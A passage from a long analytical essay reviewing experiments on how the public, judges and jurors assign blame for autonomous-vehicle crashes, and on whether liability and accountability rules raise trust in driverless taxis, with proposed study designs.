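Survey participants don't separate cause from blame very well. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked how blameworthy each driver was and how much that driver had caused a death. The answers were so similar that the researchers combined them. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) also found nearly the same pattern for both questions. A resident who says the taxi caused the crash may therefore already be blaming it.

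### The same mistake by a human and a machine

Most experiments find that people blame a machine more than a human driver for the same mistake, but the difference is usually small and sometimes disappears or reverses.

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues at Cardiff University (*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, 2023) showed 206 British adults six illustrated traffic incidents. They told half the participants that the driver was an autonomous system with an impeccable safety record, and the other half that it was an experienced person with an equally good record. In five of the six incidents, participants blamed the machine more than the person, but only when there was a collision rather than a near miss.

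In the sixth incident, which involved a stopped bus whose passengers were likely to cross the road, people blamed the human more. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a human driver to anticipate this kind of danger, but expect a machine to react better to something sudden. They tested this on 200 more people by varying the cues that a pedestrian was about to enter the road. In one version, a pedestrian at the kerb faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out, and in the other, the pedestrian faced away and stepped backwards into the road. People blamed the human more when the cues were clear, and the machine more when they were not. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.032), so the experiment needs repeating.

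If it holds, people would blame a machine more than they would blame a human driver when a pedestrian appears without warning, even though that is the company's best excuse in the invented crash.

Franklin and colleagues found less evidence that people adjust their judgement to what machines are good at. In their larger study, 317 people read about crashes in simple, novel and complex situations. They did make allowances for difficulty, with average blame falling from 73 out of 100 in simple situations to 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. But they blamed machines more than humans overall, including in novel situations, where a machine might seem to have the better excuse. This difference came mainly from two of the five stories and was not statistically significant in the other three.

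The same participants thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving. This makes it hard to argue that they blamed machines more because they had expected machines to drive better. However, they answered this question only after reading five stories that ended in crashes, which could have affected their answers.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if we separate what people predict from what they demand. Someone may think a driverless taxi will probably do badly in heavy rain and also think the company should not have sent it out in those conditions. Franklin and colleagues likewise allow that people may hold machines to a higher standard even when they consider them worse drivers.

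People also judge machines more harshly when somebody is certain to die. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) reports experiments at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf in which a vehicle that could not stop in time either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit one, two or five pedestrians. In the first experiment, 360 participants rated each act from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable). The human driver's acts averaged 3.64 and the machine's 3.18. People used much the same principles for both and gave higher ratings to acts that saved more lives, but they found each act more justifiable when a human did it. These ratings measure how acceptable a choice seemed, which is not quite the same as blame.

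In a newer Cardiff study, *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues ran three experiments with 452 people in total. In the first two, a vehicle crossed the centre line to avoid a hazard or get past an obstruction. When the line was broken, which makes crossing it legal in Britain if it is safe, people blamed the machine more than the human only in emergencies. When it was a solid double line, which makes crossing illegal, they blamed the machine more whether or not there was an emergency (4.5 out of 10, against 3.9 for the human). In the third experiment, people still blamed the machine more even though the vehicle obeyed the law and stayed in its lane. A company therefore can't count on avoiding the extra blame by programming its cars to follow every rule.

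After the illegal manoeuvre, average blame was 5.5 if the vehicle collided with another road user and 2.9 if it narrowly missed. Whether it collided depended on things outside the driver's control, such as another car backing out of a driveway. Whether the driver was a person or a machine affected blame far less, so an official should expect the public's verdict to depend more on whether anyone got hurt.

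Sometimes people blame an automated car no more than a human driver. In one of Awad and colleagues' experiments, a driver acting alone, either a person or a fully autonomous car, failed to swerve and killed a pedestrian. On a 100-point scale combining blame and causation, the human driver scored 75.7 and the car, or the company that made it, scored 75.6.

### When a person and a machine share control

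Many cars now on sale split the driving between a person and a machine. Awad and colleagues wrote stories about cars with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to watch and step in. In some stories, the second driver wrongly took over and killed a pedestrian whom the main driver would have avoided. In others, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. The scores below, again out of 100, come from an experiment with 786 Americans.

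| What happened | Human's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human drove correctly, machine swerved into the pedestrian | 19 | 84 |
| Machine drove correctly, human swerved into the pedestrian | 87 | 16 |
| Human drove at the pedestrian, machine did not step in | 78 | 53 |
| Machine drove at the pedestrian, human did not step in | 73 | 57 |
| Machine drove at the pedestrian, second machine did not step in | – | 68 and 69 |

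When only one driver made a mistake, people put most of the blame on that driver, with little difference between human and machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, even if the machine was doing the driving. A machine's blame score was 10 to 15 points lower when its partner was a human than when it was another machine. The participants had rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so this wasn't because they expected less of the machine.

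The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the danger that the person nearest to an automated system will be blamed for its failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the company that built the system, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

Awad and colleagues' results support the crumple zone idea only in part, because the people in their stories did make mistakes. Someone whose job is to watch the road, and who fails to act, deserves some blame. Blame becomes unfair when the person had no realistic chance to act. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a report that a person may need as long as 40 seconds to take over after a car's warning, and few emergencies last that long. Researchers could test the idea better by telling participants how many seconds the person had and checking whether blame falls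 to almost nothing when the time is too short.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. After the first fatal crash of a Tesla using Autopilot, in 2016, a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though Awad and colleagues point out that investigators found no evidence of this. They worry that juries would let manufacturers off too easily in such cases. Before the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to occupants because people blamed crashes on bad driving. Carmakers built cars that protected people in a crash only after national rules required it. The public may therefore put too little pressure on companies that make cars with shared control.

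But people don't always put all the blame on the human. Rachlinski and Wistrich review a study in which Liu, Du and Li described a crash much like the one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The person behind the wheel was distracted and failed to step in. Just over half of the participants thought this person should bear full legal responsibility.

### Passengers who had no control

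Nobody was driving the taxi in the hypothetical crash, even remotely, so there is no obvious person to act as a crumple zone and absorb the blame, though a passenger might. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 people. The experiments compared the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three was driving, and each vehicle caused the same injury to a pedestrian.

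People held both occupants of driverless cars more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi. This was true of both Chinese and South Korean participants, whether they imagined themselves in the car or judged someone else. Zhai and colleagues found that this was because participants thought someone who uses a driverless car ought to foresee what might go wrong, not because they thought the occupants had more control.

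This is a poor reason to blame a taxi passenger. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, a passenger who picks a driverless taxi over an average human driver is choosing the ride less likely to injure a pedestrian. The passenger also knows only what the company and the regulator have made public about the software. The argument is stronger against an owner who skips maintenance or ignores a recall, because the owner could have avoided those lapses.

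The blame may also be modest. Awad and colleagues' participants gave the occupant of a fully autonomous car about 33 points out of 100 after the car failed to avoid a pedestrian, but they gave a carmaker 36 points when a human crashed its ordinary car in the same way. Some people seem to assign a little responsibility to everyone a survey mentions. A passenger could still face hostility from neighbours or on social media, even where the law is clear that passengers don't pay.

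### Judges and jurors

Most of these participants were online volunteers who knew that nothing depended on their answers. Rachlinski and Wistrich instead tested 967 sitting trial judges from the United States and Canada, using a short questionnaire at training conferences. More than 90% of those attending probably completed it.

The case about fault went to 531 of the judges. In it, a taxi hit a woman who was crossing the road illegally and had glanced at her phone to check that her daughter was home from school. Glare from a mirrored building had fooled the human driver's eyes or, when the taxi drove itself, its sensors. The judges divided responsibility between the woman and the taxi, and assigned more to the taxi when it drove itself. The other 436 judges decided only compensation in a similar case, and their awards produced the gap of nearly $100,000 between machine and human drivers.

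The experiment rules out some simple explanations. The judges read in the questionnaire that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates, so they had no reason to treat the machine as unusually dangerous. The defendant was the same taxi company in both versions, so a general dislike of companies should have affected both equally. But the judges may have seen a software error as the company's own mistake, and a driver's error as an employee's mistake that the company had to answer for.

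Jurors may not behave like judges, and they discuss a case before deciding it. Franklin and colleagues suspect that discussion would increase the extra blame placed on machines, because people who lean only slightly one way can persuade the other jurors. But discussion might just as easily expose a double standard, and these experiments tested only individuals.

The cases that reach a jury are not a random sample either. In a 2020 article on how juries will decide cases involving autonomous vehicles, Marchant and Bazzi expect several factors to encourage lawyers to sue manufacturers over crashes for which they would not have sued a human driver. Companies could then face more lawsuits even if jurors treated machines and humans alike.

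*Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho et al., 2026) reports the largest test with ordinary people, a South Korean trial with 6,200 participants that ended in March 2026. The researchers registered the design in advance but added one part later. Each participant acted as a judge in six of 30 crashes, all at junctions at night. They watched an animation of each crash, divided the fault between the two sides and set an amount for pain and suffering. The medical bills and lost wages were always 30 million won.

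The crashes differed in whether a human or a machine was driving and how much the injured person was to blame. Some of the autonomous vehicles had an infrared camera that could have prevented the crash. Some were better than human drivers at predicting and avoiding accidents, while others were only as good.

The main group of 4,200 people first watched a short video, either about court procedure or about how liability encourages companies to prevent accidents. Half of them also answered questions about that preventive role. The researchers wanted to know whether thinking about prevention would change how people treat machines. The remaining 2,000 saw no video and read the cases without any legal terms. Cho and colleagues recruited this group separately rather than assigning people to it at random, so a difference between the two groups could have causes other than the legal language.

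The registry entry, last updated on 31 March 2026, gives no results from the main trial. A pilot with 300 people found some evidence of bias against autonomous vehicles in how people divided fault, but none in the damages they awarded. The American judges, by contrast, were harsher on autonomous vehicles in both. However, the pilot was small and led the researchers to drop or rewrite several of the cases.

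### Is the extra blame a bias?

Rachlinski and Wistrich call the judges biased. A defender of the judges could answer that a company has more control than a human driver does, which is an ordinary reason to expect more of it. The company can test how its cars brake in the rain before anyone is at risk, and it sees the records of every near miss in the fleet.

A company that profits by exposing pedestrians to risk should arguably pay for any harm that results. But its profit gives no reason to think that it was careless, so someone could fully accept this argument and still blame the company no more than a human driver.

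The evidence on whether people simply dislike companies is mixed. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a 1989 mock-jury experiment by Hans and Ermann, in which people held a corporation liable for more than an individual who had done the same thing. But they also cite Naquin and Kurtzberg, who found that people blamed organisations less when an accident came from a technical failure rather than a human error. That finding implies that a company would be blamed less if its software failed than if its driver did.

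Prejudice against driverless cars doesn't explain the results well either. In the first Cardiff study, people who already distrusted autonomous vehicles did not blame them more after a crash. Franklin and colleagues found that people who trusted the vehicles more tended to blame them slightly more, perhaps because they felt let down.

Two findings do look like bias. One is that judges awarded higher damages for the same injury when an automated system was driving. These damages are meant to match the victim's loss, and a broken leg costs the same whoever was driving. The company's control and knowledge could justify assigning it a larger share of the fault or punishing it separately, but not putting a higher value on the same injury.

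The other comes from the second Düsseldorf experiment, which had 755 participants. The researchers called the driving system "Alina" for some of them. On average, participants rated the human driver's acts 3.39 out of 6, the named machine's 3.11 and the unnamed machine's 2.86. The name closed almost half of the gap between the unnamed machine and the human. It changed nothing about who controlled the car or what they knew, so it should have made no difference if people were judging only by those things.

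But these experiments mostly asked about a car or an autonomous system, not about the company behind it. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who blame a car may be thinking of the company, or may mean only that the car caused the harm, as when we blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes. An official could learn much from their answers about how the public will treat a taxi operator only if they were thinking of the company.

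### A test that could separate bias from good reasons

A researcher could ask people directly how much blame the taxi company deserves, and vary the driver and the company's knowledge separately. Everyone would read about the invented crash, with the same injuries and wet night. The taxi would drive itself in half the versions and have an employee driving in the other half. Within each half, the company's records would already have shown late braking on wet nights in half the versions, while in the rest even careful checks would have found nothing. The table shows how much blame each explanation predicts, using made-up scores out of 100.

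| Version of the crash | If only knowledge matters | If people are only biased against machines |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives itself, company knew | 70 | 60 |
| Taxi drives itself, company could not have known | 40 | 60 |
| Employee drives, company knew | 70 | 50 |
| Employee drives, company could not have known | 40 | 50 |

Real answers would probably fall in between. The key measure is how much more people blame the company when the taxi drives itself, if the company knew the same things in both cases. Other versions could vary control by having the company either write its own software or buy it from a supplier that doesn't allow inspection. They could vary profit by having a city run the taxis at cost. If the extra blame shrinks towards zero as these details are matched, people were responding to reasons such as control and profit. If it stays, or if a friendly name can remove it, bias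 is the better explanation.

Participants may assume details that the researcher left out, for instance that a software fault will hurt more people but a tired employee will not. The questionnaire should therefore ask how likely they think another crash is. It should also ask about compensation separately from blame, because the injury is identical in every version and different amounts of compensation would be hard to defend.

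We can answer part of this from the Korean trial. Its infrared camera is less useful evidence than it seems, because people might blame a company either for a camera that failed to prevent a crash or for not fitting one. The best comparison is between human drivers and autonomous vehicles that are no better than humans at avoiding accidents. If people still assign more fault to those vehicles for the same crash, superior ability can't be the reason. If they assign more fault only to vehicles with superior ability, they are treating the machine much like a professional driver, of whom most people also expect more.

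## Testing whether accountability rules raise trust

People who would blame a driverless taxi company for a crash may still accept its taxis if they know it will have to answer for what happens. An accountability rule makes a named party answer for harm by explaining it, paying for it or losing permission to operate. Examples include strict liability and a duty to publish the cause of every crash.

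A survey by Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles for British insurers, gives little support to the common industry assumption that accountability rules win public trust. It found that 58% of drivers plan to wait for the technology to mature before buying a self-driving car, which suggests that they are waiting for better cars rather than better laws. Insurance Times' *If safety is the promise of automated vehicles* (2026) reports Thatcham's warning that the public may be reluctant to adopt self-driving cars at scale without clearer guidance on insurance and liability.

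### Four ways a liability rule could reassure people

If a city made taxi companies pay for every injury their cars cause, the rule could reassure residents in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

The simplest explanation for why accountability rules might raise trust is compensation. A pedestrian who expects quick payment for medical bills and lost wages has less to lose from a crash, even if crashes are just as likely. If compensation is what reassures people, a public fund that pays the same amount just as quickly should reassure them equally, even though the company contributes nothing to it.

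The rule also gives the company a reason to be careful. People who think about this incentive should predict fewer injuries once they hear about the rule. They should also welcome a fine that goes to the state, because the company loses the same amount even though the victim gets none of it.

A promise to pay injury claims can also be a sign that a company is confident in its safety. Suppose a safe fleet injures one person per million miles, an unsafe fleet injures four, and the average claim is $300,000. Promising to pay every claim costs the safe company 30 cents a mile and the unsafe one $1.20. If the promise attracts enough passengers to bring in an extra 60 cents a mile, only the safe company gains by making it, so people have a reason to trust a company that does. With a cap of $100,000 per claim, the promise would cost 10 and 40 cents a mile, so both companies would make it and passengers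 could not use it to tell them apart. A law that forces every company to pay would also reveal little about a company's confidence, though an unsafe company might stay out of the market. If people respond to signs of confidence, a voluntary promise should raise trust more than an identical legal duty.

Finally, the company may acknowledge a wrong. It can pay without doing so, and a victim may care more about hearing what went wrong and who accepts responsibility than about the money. If so, a public explanation and an apology should raise acceptance even with no extra payment, and a confidential settlement should raise it only a little.

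The table shows which rules should raise acceptance if people respond to only one of these things.

| Rule | Compensation | Reason to be careful | Sign of confidence | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law makes the company pay the victim | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Company volunteers to pay the victim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public fund pays the victim | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company pays a fine to the state | No | Yes | No | No |
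| Company explains and apologises to the victim | No | Hardly | No | Yes |

Most people probably respond to liability for several reasons at once. An experiment that only compares a company that pays with one that doesn't can show that liability affects trust, but not why.

### What people choose when they compare sets of rules

The largest experiment to include liability among other rules is by Hemesath and Tepe (2024), in *Multidimensional preference for technology risk regulation*. They ran a conjoint experiment on imaginary sets of rules for self-driving cars, with 1,188 people in the United States, 1,135 in Japan and 1,174 in Germany. The rules differed in six ways:

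- how safe the cars must be compared with conventional ones
- which body oversees them
- who is liable for accidents that the autopilot causes
- whom the car should protect first
- how the law protects data
- whether a human has to supervise.

In all three countries, people preferred rules that gave manufacturers more legal responsibility and set stricter safety standards. Their political beliefs and attitudes to technology made very little difference. Views on privacy and on whom the car should protect varied somewhat by culture, but there were no systematic differences between countries. This makes it less likely that support for manufacturer liability comes from national circumstances such as American lawsuits or German engineering.

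*Multidimensional Preferences for Regulating Self-Driving Cars*, an earlier conference paper by Hemesath and Tepe on the same three samples, reports strong preferences for permanent human supervision and stricter safety standards. Japanese and German respondents wanted public authorities to approve the cars, while Americans most preferred an independent expert body. Safety standards are the only main result the two papers share, so a regulator shouldn't assume that liability is the public's first demand. Driverless taxis could never satisfy the preference for permanent supervision, however much their makers had to pay.

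Readers can easily misinterpret the size of an effect in such an experiment. The usual measure is the average marginal component effect. It is the change in the probability that people choose a package when one feature changes, averaged over all the combinations of other features that it could appear with. For liability, this would be

effect = P(chosen | manufacturer liable) − P(chosen | driver liable)

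If people chose 57% of the packages that made the manufacturer liable and 43% of those that made the driver liable, the effect would be 14 percentage points. The measure combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it, so the result would not mean that 57% of people favour manufacturer liability.

The average effect can favour manufacturer liability even when most people would prefer the driver to pay. As an extreme case, suppose 30% of people care only about liability and always choose the package in which the manufacturer pays. The other 70% would slightly prefer the driver to pay, but always decide on other features. In the first group, a package in which the manufacturer pays wins every comparison with one in which the driver pays, and half of its comparisons with packages like itself. If the two kinds are equally common, it wins 75% of the time and the alternative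 25%, a difference of 50 points. Liability doesn't affect the second group's choices, so the effect in the whole sample is 0.3 × 50 = 15 points in favour of manufacturer liability, even though 70% would vote for driver liability in a referendum on that question alone.

The relative weight of each feature also depends on the options the researchers include. Safety would look more important if the strictest standard required cars to be ten times as safe as human drivers than if it required them to be slightly safer. People had to pick one of the options, as in the Moral Machine, so someone who wanted to ban the cars could still choose the package in which the manufacturer pays. The experiment is good evidence that people like manufacturer liability, but it did not measure whether the rule makes them trust the cars or accept them on their street.

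### Liability and the person who might have to pay

A Chinese survey came closer to testing acceptance. In *The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution*, Paschalidis, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2023) described a fatal crash, similar to Uber's in 2018, in which both the system and a distracted driver were at fault. The 1,524 respondents said how they would divide liability, from the human driver alone to the manufacturer alone. The researchers then gave them a randomly chosen decision by the local authority on how to divide it, and asked whether they intended to buy an automated vehicle.

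People were less inclined to buy an automated vehicle if the authority had put more liability on the driver than they would have, but their intentions did not change significantly if it had put less. A statistical analysis linked the drop in buying intentions to lower trust, more negative feelings and less willingness to accept the crash.

The one-sided result fits self-interest better than a simple wish for fair liability, because people who only wanted fairness should have been put off by both kinds of mismatch. A prospective buyer would be the driver, and could reasonably fear having to pay for the manufacturer's mistake. The result also fits a suspicion that the authorities protect manufacturers. Under either explanation, the study suggests that treating a manufacturer too leniently deters buyers, but it doesn't show that extra accountability attracts them.

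Everyone in the survey read about the same death, so differences in the harm can't explain the result. The authority's decision was assigned at random, but whether it differed from a respondent's own view also depended on that view. Respondents who held only the driver liable could never see the authority put more liability on the driver, and those who held only the manufacturer liable could never see it put less on the driver. If people who blame manufacturers are also less keen on automated cars, a simple comparison of the groups would exaggerate the effect of the authority's decision. Comparing people who started with the same view avoids this. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether the effect was exaggerated.

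A pedestrian would probably see the same decision differently, since they would not have to pay under either outcome. They would mainly want to know whether someone with enough money has to pay and whether the company has a reason to fix the fault. A driverless taxi passenger's position is closer to the pedestrian's than to the buyer's, because passengers would rarely be legally liable.

### Whose assurance counts

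In a conjoint experiment with 220 people, *Building Trust in Intelligent Automation* compared five kinds of assurance about autonomous vehicles: technical, provider, legal, certifier and social protection. Legal and certifier protection, which both come from outside the company, may have built trust better than the manufacturer's own efforts, especially among some groups of users, since people differed in which assurances they preferred. This gives some reason to doubt that people mainly respond to a company's confidence. If they did, the company's own promises should persuade them more than the law does.

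The sample was small, and the study concerned the initial trust of people who might hand over control to a car, not of pedestrians. Participants may also have thought the manufacturer risked little by making its promise. By the earlier calculation, a promise reveals confidence only if an unsafe company would lose more than it could gain by making it, and ordinary customers cannot check that. An outside body gives them something else to rely on, though they then have to trust that body.

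Similarly, after public workshops on how safe automated vehicles should be, research published by the UK government concluded that the government should define the safety benchmark and independent assessors should verify it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum et al., 2026) reports that certification labels make people more willing to adopt AI by increasing trust.

None of this separates accountability from inspection. A certifier checks a machine before it causes harm, while a liability rule applies afterwards. People could value the certificate because it makes the car seem safer, without having any view about who should be held responsible for a crash.

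### Trust in the regulator and trust in the machine

Rules can also affect different kinds of trust in opposite directions, as Sullivan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with 1,412 American adults, reported in *Self-Driving Technology and Its Acceptance*. The researchers consulted police officers and injury lawyers to choose two rules that participants would imagine coming from the federal road safety agency. One rule required a visible marking whenever a vehicle was driving itself. The other required users to earn, and periodically renew, a certificate that they understood the technology's limits. Some groups imagined one of the rules, another imagined both, and a control group imagined neither.

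The study measured acceptance by asking how comfortable people were with allowing the vehicles on public roads, on freeways and in their own city, each on a five-point scale. It is therefore one of the few experiments about people who share the road with the vehicles, whether or not they would use them. The table gives the estimated changes compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

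| Rule and respondents | Trust in the government agency | Trust in the technology | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking, Democrats | +0.21 | −0.27 | −0.07* |
| Marking, Republicans | +0.90 | −0.03* | +0.58 |
| Certificate, Democrats | +0.06* | – | +0.15* |
| Certificate, Republicans | +0.56 | – | +0.39 |

The marking raised trust in the agency but lowered Democrats' trust in the cars. Sullivan and colleagues compare it to a warning label, since people may think that if other drivers need a warning, the car isn't very good. Republicans started with less trust in both the technology and the agency's ability to regulate it, so the marking improved their view of the agency, and they had no high opinion of the cars for it to damage. The certificate raised trust in other drivers by 0.33. Together, the two rules raised acceptance in the whole population more than either did alone.

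The researchers assigned the rules at random, so the descriptions probably caused the changes in acceptance. It is less certain that trust explains those changes, because people reported their trust and acceptance in the same questionnaire, and a favourable reaction to a rule could have raised both. Yoo's Korean study of perceived fairness had the same weakness.

Neither rule makes anyone pay, apologise or explain a crash. Republicans still became noticeably more comfortable with the cars, apparently because somebody was regulating them. If an experiment compares a liability rule with no rule, any gain in trust could therefore come from the mere presence of a regulator. A better comparison would be a rule that looks just as official but doesn't change liability.

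The certificate would also have no direct equivalent for a driverless taxi, because passengers don't supervise the car. A city might instead certify the staff who assist the cars remotely, but that could have a different effect.

### Rules for testing before the cars are ready

Officials have to set some rules for automated vehicles before anyone knows how safe they will be. Ardeshiri and Vij (2022), in *Public preferences for testing and trialling of CAV technologies*, asked 2,993 Australian adults about trials of connected and automated vehicles (CAVs). About 79% supported trials in Australia, but only 19% thought tests should take place in cities with no restrictions. The researchers sorted people into four groups by the trade-offs they made between public safety and the speed of development.

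| Share of sample | Attitude to risk and delay | Where to test |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Would rather have the technology later | Not on public roads |
| 51% | Want it soon, but accept no risk to safety | Public roads with little traffic, in suburbs and regional areas |
| 19% | Would wait about five more years to limit deaths and injuries from testing | No preference |
| 9% | Want it as soon as possible, whatever the effect on road safety | Public roads |

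The third group wanted testing to cause fewer than five deaths and fewer than 50 serious injuries a year. In the invented region where Design A would eventually save 30 lives a year, a five-year delay to meet those limits would result in 150 more deaths. Respondents might have chosen differently if they had seen the deaths from delay next to the deaths from testing.

The largest group wanted assurance that the cars would hurt no one, which no regulator can promise because any car on a public road could hurt someone. A liability rule wouldn't meet this demand either, because it assumes that some people will get hurt. The two most cautious groups and the enthusiasts all wanted a standby driver in the car during tests. Some may have seen this person as an extra safeguard and others as someone who could answer for a mistake.

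The survey also asked whether people would be comfortable entrusting a close family member to an automated vehicle that the Australian government had deemed safe. About 45% agreed and 33% disagreed. Official approval therefore isn't enough for many people, but the survey can't show how much it helps, because it didn't ask the same question about a vehicle without approval.

Ardeshiri and Vij conclude that Australia's cautious approach matches public opinion, but add that this doesn't make the approach correct. Industry representatives criticised it for putting short-term safety ahead of innovation.

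### A good name compared with a duty to answer

A company might gain much of the same trust by being well known. That trust would come from beliefs about what the company is like, rather than from rules about what happens to it after it causes harm. Reputation and accountability can overlap, because a famous company may have more to lose from a scandal.

Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024), in *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, measured the effect of prestige separately from performance. They gave 578 German-speaking participants short descriptions of a human, a simple computer program or a self-learning AI that diagnosed cancer, selected job applicants or checked facts for a newspaper. The organisation using the person or machine was near the top or bottom of a ranking. The descriptions also varied in whether the task ended well, whether the person or machine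 gave reasons, and whether it made more mistakes about people with a migration background. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how morally acceptable it was to use the person or machine.

A top-ranked organisation raised the AI's rating by 0.20 and giving reasons raised it by 0.52, while a bad outcome lowered it by 1.12 and biased results by 0.77. On these estimates, a low-ranked organisation whose AI gives reasons would score about 0.3 points higher than a top-ranked one whose AI doesn't, all else equal. That is encouraging for rules that require explanations. But these explanations were reasons for a diagnosis, given to patients as part of the service. People may be less impressed when a company explains a crash to the person it injured.

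The effect of prestige is small, but participants already knew how the task had turned out. Some may sensibly have read the ranking as evidence about cases they hadn't seen. Schenk and colleagues lean towards another explanation, that people expect more of a prestigious organisation and interpret its actions more kindly. They had thought that prestige might matter most for AI, where people are least certain what to expect, but its effects on judgements of humans, programs and AI did not differ significantly.

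The participants were mostly young and well educated, and none of the cases involved a vehicle. Still, an experiment on taxi liability should include both a well-known company and an unknown one. If the same promise to pay raises trust only in the well-known company, people are probably relying on its name. If it raises trust equally in both, they are more likely to be responding to the promise.

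### From answers to behaviour

Hardly any of these respondents faced the consequences of their choices. In *Does Trust Even Matter*, Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025) studied actual decisions to use autonomous vehicles and found that they did not match the trust people reported. Participants who initially distrusted the vehicles later acted against that distrust. Fink and colleagues suggest that people then adjusted their attitudes to fit what they had done, and that the situation mattered more than trust did.

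Behaviour can also make people seem more accepting than they are. A passenger may take a driverless taxi because it is cheap or because no other car is nearby, and still want the company to face stricter rules. A pedestrian's behaviour is even harder to interpret, since someone who keeps walking to work on streets with driverless taxis hasn't thereby agreed to their presence.

Most people in the Australian project supported trials, but only 23% would prefer to use a highly automated car, according to *CAVs and Australians*, a summary by iMOVE, the transport research centre that ran the project. About a third had no preference between levels of automation. Evidence about buyers, such as the Chinese survey, therefore can't replace evidence about neighbours. Companies need buyers and passengers, but a regulator who issues a permit must also answer to everyone else on the street.

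### Trust that the machine hasn't earned

A rule that reliably raised trust could still do harm. A pedestrian who believes that a certified taxi always stops may step out sooner, and city officials who believe it may inspect the fleet less often. People who trusted Cruise because it had full approval, for example, would have trusted the wrong company.

Officials have mixed motives here. The National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle trial guidelines*, which apply to trials in Australia, aim to set minimum safety standards and to raise awareness and acceptance of automated vehicles. An agency with both aims may hesitate to publish a finding that would improve road safety but make the public more nervous about these vehicles.

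A better aim is to help people tell safe machines from unsafe ones. Let T be the average trust that people place in a machine. The benefit of a rule can then be measured by how much it widens the gap in trust between a safe machine and an unsafe one:

D = (T_safe − T_unsafe with the rule) − (T_safe − T_unsafe without it)

Suppose that without any rule people give a safe fleet 50 out of 100 for trust and an unsafe one 40. An official seal raises the scores to 70 and 65. Average trust rises by more than 20 points, but the gap between the fleets halves, so D, the change in that gap, is −5. A duty to publish every crash instead changes the scores to 60 and 30. Average trust is unchanged, so an ordinary survey would show no effect, but D is +20 because people have become much better at judging which fleet to trust.

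Voluntary liability has an advantage by this measure if the company can pay, because the promise costs an unsafe company more than a safe one. A compulsory rule can still help if it makes each company's claims public. Prestige does worse because it can raise acceptance even when the machine hasn't improved.

### A field test

A regulator could learn more by introducing accountability rules in some places before others. Suppose a company is about to start service in 40 districts across several cities, with the same cars and software in each. The regulator chooses 20 districts by lot for a payment guarantee, under which the company pays medical bills within 30 days and leaves arguments about fault until later. In half of each group of 20, also chosen by lot, the company must explain every injury crash in public and meet the injured person. Ten districts would then have both rules, ten only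 the guarantee, ten only the explanations and meetings, and ten neither. Everyone would keep their ordinary legal rights, and every district would have both rules a year later.

Researchers would interview 100 residents in each district, chosen from a list of addresses and including people who never use the taxis. They would ask residents whether the service should keep its permit, how many injuries they expect and whether they had heard of the rules. Ridership would show how customers respond. The city could learn how everyone else behaves by holding a binding vote among residents of selected streets on whether to keep a taxi pick-up point there.

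People in the same district share local news and streets, so 4,000 interviews contain less information than 4,000 independent ones. If the correlation between neighbours' answers is 0.02, the effective sample is

4,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.02) ≈ 1,340

With about 670 effective interviews in each group being compared, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of around 8 percentage points in support, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

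Residents' injury estimates would show whether the guarantee also makes the cars seem safer. If explanations raise support without any extra payment, acknowledgement probably matters. The shared software makes it harder for the company to have its cars drive more cautiously only where it has promised to pay, but researchers should still check its records of hard braking and near misses. News can also spread between districts, which would make the rules look less effective than they are.

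Real crashes would be rare. If the taxis drove half a million miles in each of the 40 districts during the year, Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles would mean about 13 cars in injury crashes. That is too few to compare how victims react to each rule, but researchers could interview the victims in depth. They could also see whether the company keeps its promises, which they cannot learn from a vignette.

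Testing whether a rule makes people trust a dangerous fleet has to rely on invented records, because putting such a fleet on the road would be unethical. After the interviews about the real service, residents could read about two unnamed companies operating under the rules in their own district, one with a good crash record and one with a bad one. If the payment guarantee raises trust in both by the same amount, it makes people feel better about taxis without helping them recognise a dangerous company.

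## Choosing who pays for a crash

Even with the payment guarantee in that field test, the law still has to decide who finally bears the loss. A good rule would get injured people paid, give whoever could have prevented the crash a reason to prevent the next one, and put the cost where people think it belongs. These aims often conflict, as the hypothetical crash on the wet night shows.

### The same crash under five rules

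**Negligence of a human user.** English courts, like most American ones, decide ordinary car crashes by asking whether a driver was careless. If so, the driver's insurer pays. Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, explains that this is cheap because English courts hold every driver, even a learner, to the standard of an experienced, skilled and careful one, and treat fault as a matter of common sense. Few cases therefore need expert witnesses, and most settle before trial.

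The pedestrian would probably get nothing from such a claim, because nobody was driving. The pedestrian can't sue the taxi either, because the law treats it as property and only people and organisations can commit legal wrongs. They could accuse the company's staff of poor maintenance or monitoring, but would need evidence. The company learns little from a rule that depends on finding fault in people who had no control over the brakes.

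When a car has a human supervisor, crash victims at least have someone to sue. But Morgan objects more strongly to blaming a supervisor who had no realistic chance to react than to holding a learner to an experienced driver's standard.

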